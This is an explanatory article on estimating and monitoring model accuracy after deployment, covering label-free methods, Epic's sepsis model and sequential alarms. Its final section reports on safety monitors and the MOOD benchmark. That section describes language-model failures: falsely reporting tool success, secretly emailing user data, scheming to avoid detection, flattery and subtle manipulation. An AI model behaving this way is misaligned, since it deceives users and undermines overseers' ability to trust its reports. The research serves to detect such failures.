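On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 75% accuracy on the old images scores 0.674 on the probit scale, so the line predicts 0.972 × 0.674 − 0.274 = 0.381 on the new images, or 64.9% accuracy. The line fitted with labels had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and predicts 62.9%.

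A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table compares this version's average error with ATC's, in percentage points, and gives R² for the agreement line.

| New data | Agreement line | ATC | R² of the agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.995 |
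| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 | 12.1 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 0.226 |

The main advantage of this method is that users can tell without labels when its estimate may be unreliable. For the wildlife and tissue images, the agreement points were widely scattered, which would give a user reason to distrust the estimate. The other methods have no such check. But if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, the agreement line won't move, and the estimate will be wrong without any warning.

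The method also needs several networks. Someone with only one can use versions saved during its training. With those, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet test. A hospital that buys a finished classifier would have to ask the vendor for the saved versions. Baek and colleagues also found that the two lines don't match for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

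### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Researchers had tested most of these methods on only a few datasets, often with artificially damaged inputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Besides ATC and the agreement line, the methods include the change in average confidence and the share of predictions that survive small edits to an image. Another, dispersion, measures how far apart the predicted categories lie in the network's internal features. COT and COTT compare the classifier's predictions on the new inputs with the mix of labels in the old data.

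Several of the methods produce a score that should rise with accuracy, without estimating accuracy itself. Yu's team therefore tested whether each method put the models in the right order. For n models, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's rank by the method's score and its rank by true accuracy. The correct order gives 1, the reverse order gives −1, and an order unrelated to accuracy gives about 0. If a method orders four models correctly except for swapping the middle two, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The researchers called a method effective on a dataset if ρ was above 0.7.

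| New data | ATC | Agreement line | Dispersion | COTT | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.903 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.323 | 0.986 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.678 | 0.955 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.747 | 0.668 | 2 |
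| Chest X-rays of women with disease | 0.052 | −0.530 | 0.782 | −0.853 | 1 |

Nine methods worked on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, the kind of data their inventors had usually tested them on. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, ATC and the agreement line ranked 109 models by accuracy almost perfectly. On the tissue slides and chest X-rays, ATC's ranking was barely related to accuracy, and the agreement line tended to rank the worse models higher.

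Dispersion did well on both of these medical datasets, but those results don't justify using it in hospitals. Its correlation was −0.850 on a set of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not. No method was effective on all 29 datasets, and on three of them no method was effective. Without labels, there is no reliable way to know which method will suit the next shift.

The chest X-ray correlations are less precise than they look. They come from 30 models, but these are six combinations of architecture and pretraining, each trained with five random seeds, so there are fewer than 30 independent comparisons. ATC's correlation of 0.052 is indistinguishable from zero. Still, five of the ten methods had correlations of −0.5 or lower on this dataset, which is a strong warning.

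### Why confident mistakes defeat these methods

All three approaches estimate accuracy from either one model's confidence or the agreement between models. Both may stay the same when the models rely on a shortcut and it fails. Suppose several networks learn to detect snow instead of wolves, and are 90% accurate where wolves usually appear in snow and huskies usually don't. In a town that has only huskies, half of them photographed in snow, their accuracy falls to 50%. But they detect snow as reliably as before, so their confidence stays the same and ATC still estimates 90%. They also agree as often as before, because they all learned the same shortcut, so the agreement line gives 90% too.

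The ranking of models by accuracy can even reverse on new data. If some models rely on the shortcut more than others, they may have the highest accuracy on old data and the lowest on inputs where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. The simplest version of the agreement line predicts new accuracy from old accuracy with a single rising line, so it always ranks models by their old accuracy. Teney's team found that, on tissue slides from a new hospital, higher old accuracy sometimes went with lower new accuracy.

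Yu and colleagues suspect overconfidence of this kind in all three of their datasets that contain a known misleading cue. In one, a set of face photographs, most blond people are women, and models trained on it tend to be confident that blond men aren't blond. In the X-ray dataset, the cues are sex and race, and they tested the models only on women who were ill.

Another possible explanation is that everyone in that X-ray test set has the same label, so the test also involves an extreme label shift. This probably explains the poor results of COT and COTT, which assume that the mix of labels stays about the same. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), a related method did better than average confidence, and most of its error-rate estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. It uses the mix of labels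 in the training data as its reference, so its estimates could also be wrong if the real mix changed.

However, label shift alone doesn't explain the other failures. Yu's team tested five methods on PACS pictures from one category at a time. These test sets also had a single label each, but they had no strong misleading cue. The average correlation for each category ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, so the methods still worked fairly well. This supports the view that misleading cues cause much of the failure.

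Shortcuts don't always make ATC's estimate wrong. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that uses two features. The real feature always points to the right answer but varies in strength, and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. The classifier's errors and its least confident predictions all occur where the two features conflict. If conflicts become twice as common, the errors and the least confident predictions both double in number, and ATC's estimate remains correct. But if the real feature also becomes weaker in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy. A hospital can't tell from unlabelled scans whether the real feature has weakened too.

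### A good ranking can come with a wrong estimate

A method with a high rank correlation helps a developer choose between models, but its individual estimates may still be wrong. Suppose three models have true accuracies of 60%, 65% and 70%, and a method estimates 80%, 85% and 90%. The rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is 20 percentage points too high. Hospital A wants to know whether its only classifier still works, and a correct ranking of models doesn't help with that.

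The change in average confidence ranked models well on the rebuilt ImageNet test, with a correlation of 0.958 in ODP-Bench, but it estimated their accuracy poorly. When Baek's team subtracted the fall in confidence from each model's old accuracy to estimate its new accuracy, the estimates were off by 11.5 points on average. The two studies used different sets of models, so the comparison is rough. ATC had the same problem on wildlife images, where its ranking just missed the 0.7 mark but its estimates were off by 12.1 points.

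One way to turn a score into an accuracy estimate is to look at how the score and accuracy have moved together in the past. Elsahar and Galle did this for language software in *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models*, using more than 500 simulated shifts. They found that shifts of the same size affected different models differently. They therefore used labelled data from several sources to fit a separate line for each model, predicting its drop in accuracy from the size of the shift. The predictions were off by an average of 2.15 points for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 0.89 points for identifying parts of speech.

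This works only if the next shift resembles the earlier ones. Garg's team fitted such a line to the change in confidence, using shifts involving familiar kinds of living things, and tested it on unfamiliar kinds. The line reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 24.4 points to 13.3. ATC, which used no labels from shifted data, had an error of 10.2 points.

### A test for a fall in accuracy

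A user may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin, m. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this. The user sets m, and the test returns "suitable" if there is strong enough evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than m, and "inconclusive" otherwise. D3M instead raises an alarm when disagreement is unusually high.

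The filter calculates 12 signals from the classifier's outputs for each input. They include the highest confidence, the gap between the top two categories, and the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread over many categories. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, combines them into an estimated probability that the prediction is correct:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·s(x) + b))),

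where s(x) is the list of signals. The developer fits the weights w and the constant b on a separate set of labelled examples from the old source.

The filter then compares the average of p on the new inputs with its average on the old test examples. Most tests start from the assumption that nothing has changed, so a small sample tends to produce a reassuring result. The filter instead starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than m, and requires evidence against it. The test statistic is

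t = (new average + m − old average) / √(s²_new/n_new + s²_old/n_old),

where s² is the variance of p in each set and n is the number of inputs. With large samples and a 5% significance level, the answer is "suitable" if t is above about 1.64.

Suppose the margin is 3 points. The average of p falls from 0.95 on 1,000 old scans to 0.94 on 1,000 new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both sets. Then t = 0.02/0.0067 = 3.0, and the filter returns "suitable". With only 100 new scans and the same averages, t is 1.3, and the result is "inconclusive".

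Pouget's team tested the filter on satellite images in nearly 29,000 experiments, with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the new images than on the old ones. When accuracy was at least 3 points higher, it returned "suitable" more than 80% of the time. Its result was often inconclusive for smaller improvements, and it wrongly returned "suitable" for a few sets with smaller drops.

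These results are encouraging, but the many experiments reused only three trained models and 46 sets of images, combined with different splits of the old data. On satellite images from new years or regions, the filter's answers were correct 91.9% of the time. Accuracy had fallen in nearly 75% of these cases, so a filter that always answered "inconclusive" would have been correct that often. A fairer sign of the filter's quality is that it wrongly approved only 1.8% of the sets on which accuracy had fallen.

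The filter is supposed to keep such wrong approvals below 5%, but this guarantee depends on how well p is calibrated on the new data. Let δ_old and δ_new be the amounts by which the average of p exceeds true accuracy on the old and new distributions. The guarantee holds if the user replaces the margin m with

m′ = m + δ_old − δ_new.

Suppose p is accurate on the old scans but 5 points too high on the new ones, perhaps because the classifier makes confident mistakes. A 3-point margin then becomes −2 points, so the filter should approve the classifier only if the classifier's estimated accuracy has risen by at least 2 points. A user unaware of the error could keep the 3-point margin and approve a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by almost 8 points.

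Pouget and colleagues show that no such guarantee is possible without knowing these calibration errors, and they left the margin uncorrected in their experiments. They also restrict the filter to covariate shift and warn that it measures average accuracy, which isn't enough where every prediction matters. They suggest that the developer regularly label a small sample from the new setting to estimate δ_new. If accuracy is about 90%, estimating δ_new to within 3 points could take almost 400 labels, enough for the hospital to measure the classifier's accuracy directly with about the same precision.

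## The Epic sepsis model: checking predictions against what happened to patients

A hospital can also compare a classifier's predictions with what later happened to its patients. One of the best-documented examples involves a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites.

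### Outside tests of the first version

In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already given most of them timely antibiotics. The remaining 183 patients, about 1 in 38 of those flagged, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

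*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, reports that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and that it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

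Later tests confirmed that the model often did worse than Epic reported. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the first version with 922,754 patients (apparently hospital stays, since the total includes the 38,455 stays from Michigan) at 11 sites. The pooled AUC was 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Individual sites ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72. The team estimated that 99.7% of the variation between sites came from real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital.

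The pooled figure also comes mostly from one hospital network, which includes nine of the 11 sites and supplied 87% of the stays. The other two results both come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so some stays may be counted twice. Within the network, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This is likely because an abnormal heart rate or blood test is a weak sign of sepsis on a ward where many patients have such results.

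### Version 2 in four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each health system can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

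| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 is clearly better than the first version, which ran in the background on the same patients. The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic's own AUCs for version 2, from 0.83 to 0.86, fall within the range that the outside test found.

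A hospital can't choose a threshold from a good AUC alone. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so copying Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. The table also slightly overstates the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the team excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because early scores without one are unreliable. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

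### Why a good AUC can come with mostly false alarms

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, mainly because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, provide figures for a full example. They tested version 2, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, which gives roughly these counts:

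| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,470 |
| All | 1,049 | 30,900 | 31,950 |

Only 14.5% of the alerts were correct, so there were about six false alarms for every true one. AUC doesn't reflect this because it measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, regardless of how common sepsis is. These hospitals had about 29 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, so false alarms for one in eight of the patients without sepsis outnumbered the true alerts.

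The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the number of correct alerts for each false one:

odds that an alert is correct = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) × (cases / non-cases).

The first factor is 0.62/0.124 = 5, so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by five. The second is 1 to 29.5, and the product is about 1 to 6. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 68% of alerts would be correct on a ward where 30% of patients develop sepsis, and 5% on a ward where 1% do. For half the alerts to be correct at the Boston hospitals, the model would have to raise false alarms in about 2% of stays without sepsis, instead of 12.4%.

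Whether six false alarms per case are too many depends on what staff do after an alert. A nurse can recheck seven patients to find one with sepsis, but giving all seven strong antibiotics would be harder to justify.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers decide by applying a set of rules to the patient's records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three such sets to the same 198,494 stays in the Mass General Brigham health system. The predictions came from a copy of version 2 of Epic's model that the team had trained on local records.

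| Definition | Main use | Stays with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

For the same patients and scores, the AUC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis. The definition that makes the model look best also depends on the measure. The AUC is highest under SEP-1, but alerts are most often correct under Sepsis-3, which was used in training and counts the most cases. At a threshold of 9, 11.4% of flagged patients met the Sepsis-3 definition.

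This makes it hard to compare studies. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier study of the first version that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range and far above Michigan's 0.63. The hospitals were different too, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. A hospital that checks its model every year should keep the definition fixed, because a change in the definition could look like a change in the model.

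### Counting patients or counting predictions

The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and most studies reduce each patient's scores to one. Tuttle and colleagues got the AUC of 0.86 by taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else.

The researchers then counted each prediction separately. For each hour after the first two, they took a patient's highest score in the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUC was 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for every correct one. If a patient sets off an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, counting by patient leaves out Monday's alert, but counting by prediction makes it a false alarm. A nurse called to the bedside on Monday would probably also consider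 it a false alarm.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for a few hours so that staff are interrupted less. When Tuttle's team simulated silencing them for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced later alerts that would have come closer to onset.

Other studies found a smaller drop. Scoring each prediction separately, Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta's team measured 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both teams tested locally adjusted models. Tuttle's team also calculated a separate AUC for each hour since admission and averaged them, so the result didn't rise just because the model gave higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis began. Even in the more favourable study by Wong's team, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed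 by sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is right for every purpose. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can count by patient. If its alerts interrupt staff, it should also count by prediction.

### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

A sepsis warning is of little use if treatment has already begun. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the score. The input works much like a shortcut, because it is correlated with the label and so improves measured accuracy, but it gives the doctor no new information.

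The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a test of this problem on 77,000 hospitalized adults. The model looked accurate when the evaluation included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the evaluation included only predictions made before treatment.

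In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in daily use at two emergency departments in Houston. Of the 145,885 visits they examined, 2,253 had both sepsis and an alert. In half of those 2,253 visits, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

Version 2 seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. When Wong's team counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), instead of all those made before the onset of sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta's team found little or no drop when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they counted only those made before the first lactate test, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89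 to 0.75. A measure of how often alerts are correct rose in the same analysis, so the mix of patients had probably changed too. The drop is still a reason for a hospital to run this check on its own records.

### Outcomes that arrive late and change

Labels are only available after a delay, even when everyone agrees on how to define sepsis. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 6 to 11 days in the four health systems, and researchers then need time to collect and analyse the records. The 2021 Michigan study covered hospital stays that ended in 2019. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version of the model as of August 2025.

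Acting on the alerts can also change the labels. Suppose that, without any alerts, 100 patients would develop sepsis, and the model would flag 60 of them along with 240 other patients. Its sensitivity is 60%, and 20% of its alerts are correct. If doctors act on the alerts and early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the flagged patients, the records will show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Sensitivity then appears to drop to 50% and the share of correct alerts to 13%, even though the alerts helped prevent 20 cases.

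Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ failure plus a culture and antibiotics, which doctors decide whether to order. Suppose alerts have no effect on who develops sepsis, but they prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 30 flagged patients whose organs are failing for other reasons. Those 30 then count as sepsis cases, so the records contain 130 cases, 90 of them flagged. Sensitivity appears to have risen to 69%, and the share of correct alerts to 30%.

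Wong's and Ostermayer's teams both warn that alerts may have affected their labels in this second way. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the hospitals already used alerts from the first version and the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the change. That is somewhat reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed the same if alerts prevented some cases and added others.

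A hospital can avoid both effects by first running the model silently, so that it scores patients without showing anyone the results. Dutta's and Tuttle's teams did this, and Patel and colleagues recommend it as the minimum before any hospital switches on the alerts. Once the alerts are live, the hospital can no longer tell from its records what would have happened without them.

### Reviewing a random sample

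After a model goes live, someone still has to supply labels, including for patients who had no alert.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for a use that UK law does not yet allow, in which software reports chest X-rays as normal and no radiologist looks at them. Hospitals normally check such reports by looking for discrepancies between readers, but they can't do this without a human report to compare. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the software calls normal. They doubt that hospitals can rely on staff to report errors, because people report few problems with medical devices.

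For a sepsis model, a doctor could review the full records of randomly chosen patients who had no alert. The model missed 399 cases among about 27,470 such stays in Boston, so a reviewer there would find about one missed case in every 69 records. This is slow, and estimating the miss rate takes many records, for the reasons given for the injury classifier. But a review can also find cases that both the doctors and the model missed, which automatic labels can't. As Wong and colleagues point out, their definition of sepsis excludes patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics, so the automatic labels would count the missing alert as correct for those patients.

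The reviewer should reach a judgment before seeing the model's answer. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) had readers at two British hospital trusts accept or reject an AI system's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the software stayed stable at one trust. At the other it rose, which the team interprets as a sign of growing overreliance. The readers may instead have learned that the software was usually right, and the rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a high rate of agreement as evidence that its software is accurate.

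### Checking every week without too many false alarms

A hospital that labels a few cases each week will want to know when the results are bad enough to act on. If it runs an ordinary statistical test every week, false alarms add up. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

Sequential monitoring avoids this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the hospital checks. In the version developed by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the hospital follows the average error rate over all the weeks so far:

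R̄_t = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_t)/t,

where R_t is the true error rate in week t. The hospital knows only estimates of these rates, so it calculates two limits. U_0 is an upper limit on the error rate before deployment, R_0, and L_t is a lower limit on R̄_t. With ε as the increase that the hospital is willing to tolerate, the alarm goes off if

L_t > U_0 + ε.

The method calculates U_0 so that the chance of it being below R_0 is at most δ_S, and the lower limits L_t so that the chance of any of them ever being above the true average R̄_t is at most δ_T. If all these limits hold and the average error rate never exceeds R_0 + ε, then L_t ≤ R̄_t ≤ R_0 + ε ≤ U_0 + ε every week, so the alarm doesn't go off. A false alarm can therefore happen only if a limit fails, and the chance of this is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitoring lasts.

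The price is that the limits have to be cautious, so the alarm can be slow when labels are scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, speed it up by having a second model label the cases that nobody has time to review. They use the few true labels to correct the second model's mistakes. The estimated error rate for a week is

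ηA + (B − ηC),

where A is the error rate on the unreviewed cases according to the second model's labels, B is the error rate on the reviewed cases according to the true labels, and C is the error rate on the same reviewed cases according to the second model. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays in a week, and doctors review 50 of them at random. A language model processes the notes for the other 950 and flags the sepsis model's prediction as wrong in 13% of them. In the 50 reviewed stays, the language model flags 6 errors (12%) and the doctors find 8 (16%). With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 13% + (16% − 12%) = 17%.

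The guarantee holds even if the second model is inaccurate. Because doctors choose the stays at random, A and C are equal on average and cancel out, leaving the true error rate. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, so the lower limit can be closer to the estimate and the alarm can go off sooner. If the second model is poor, the method can use data from earlier weeks to give it less weight.

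Zhang's team tested the method with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images. In the second, they gave a language model harder questions from step 200. The table shows when the average error rate passed the tolerated level and when each alarm went off.

| | Noisy images | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error passed the tolerated level | step 600 | step 280 |
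| Alarm with true labels and a second model | about 760 | about 500 |
| Alarm with true labels only | about 800 | about 530 |

The second model cut the delay by about a fifth in the first experiment and an eighth in the second. With GPT-4.1 as the second model and η adjusted over time, the alarm for the harder questions came at about step 450. An alarm that used no true labels never detected the noise. The gains are useful but modest. The team allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a hospital that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

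The running average can also hide a sudden failure. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 20%, and the hospital tolerates 10%. The average won't pass 10% for another 50 weeks, and the alarm will usually come even later. Restarting the average every few months would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the hospital would have to divide the false-alarm probability it allows among the restarts.

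The guarantee holds only if the reviewed cases are a random sample of that week's patients. If doctors review only patients with alerts, A and C no longer cancel out. The method also can't correct the diagnoses used as true labels, so if an alert changes who gets diagnosed with sepsis, it also changes the error rate that the hospital monitors. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how long the method takes to detect a failing model.

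### Who is responsible for the checks

So far, most of this work has fallen to hospitals, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Patel's team advises hospitals to budget for a silent trial, a full local study and continued monitoring. That is realistic for a university hospital with its own researchers, but much harder for a small hospital.

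US regulators have begun to look for a shared approach. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a non-profit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, said the Food and Drug Administration had given it a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the framework, which should track how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. Schabacker gave no timetable. ECRI has also begun to collect reports of problems with AI. These reports can reveal serious faults, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported.

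Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before installing a tool, who has the authority to overrule it or take it out of use. Someone also has to decide when it is safe to switch it back on. These decisions are harder to make once staff rely on the tool. Wong's team would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently and compare them, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

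## Safety monitors for language models that meet unfamiliar failures

A company that runs a chatbot may never find out that an answer was dishonest, whereas a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis. Many developers therefore use a safety monitor, a classifier that reads a language model's conversations and flags those that look harmful or dishonest. Some monitors are guard models, which are language models trained to sort conversations into safe and unsafe. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal numbers and take very little computation to run. A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as the monitor. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor of this last kind, which reviews the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people.

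Safety monitors regularly receive new kinds of input, because users keep finding new uses for a model and developers keep replacing the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures will inevitably appear only under the full range of real use. A monitor trained on known failures therefore has to recognise ones that its developers never thought of.

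### A test with some failures left out of training

This ability is hard to test on existing monitors, because their developers trained them on huge collections of known failures. Any new failure that researchers publish will probably end up in the next training set too. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They then tested the monitors on seven well-known kinds of failure that they had left out:

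- **Jailbreaks:** a disguised request gets a harmful answer.
- **False reports about tools:** the model pretends that a function call (a request to another program) worked, or that a missing function exists.
- **Hidden tool use:** the model secretly does something the user didn't ask for, such as emailing the user's data to someone.
- **Insecure code:** the model writes a program with a security hole.
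- **Scheming:** the model's written reasoning contains a plan to cause harm and avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the model flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Control:** the model subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions.

The team named the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. The monitor's safety training doesn't include the kinds of failure in the benchmark, but the underlying language models were probably trained on ordinary text that described many of them. The team argues that a monitor learns what counts as unsafe mostly from the safety training.

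A guard model might miss a kind of failure that was absent from its training data. In one example, function calls always succeed in the training data, and those conversations are labelled safe. In the test, a user asks the assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The function returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that it added the task. If the guard model has learned that conversations with function calls are safe, it will clear this one. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could flag it, because nothing like the error appeared in training.

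### How a detector scores one conversation

The shift alarms described earlier compare whole batches of inputs, but a monitor has to judge each conversation separately. Feng's team tried several detectors that can do this, and the two most useful measured distance and surprise.

The first detector uses the list of numbers h that the guard model's last layer computes for a conversation. The team recorded these lists for the safe training conversations and calculated their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The score for a new conversation is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

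D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Suppose h has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A conversation that is 5 above average on the second number has a distance of 0.5, which is ordinary, but one that is 5 above average on the first has a distance of 5, which is very unusual. The method worked best with the numbers computed at the end of the conversation, which can reflect everything that came before.

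The second detector is a language model trained on safe conversations. It gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability p based on the preceding text. Perplexity summarises how surprising the n tokens are:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p).

Many unlikely tokens can raise a conversation's perplexity more than a few extremely unlikely ones. If a conversation has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If 60 of those tokens are instead flattering words with a probability of 0.05 each, perplexity doubles to 4. But if the only unlikely tokens are the five in an error message, perplexity rises only to 2.3, even if each has a probability of 0.001. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern: perplexity helped with sycophancy, where many words are unusual, but not with failed function calls, where few are.

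The team added λ times the detector's score to the guard model's score. They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the monitor caught, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe ones. They didn't use the seven new kinds of failure to choose λ or the threshold.

### What the monitors caught

The table gives the share of each kind of failure that the monitors caught, using Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

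| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Control | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
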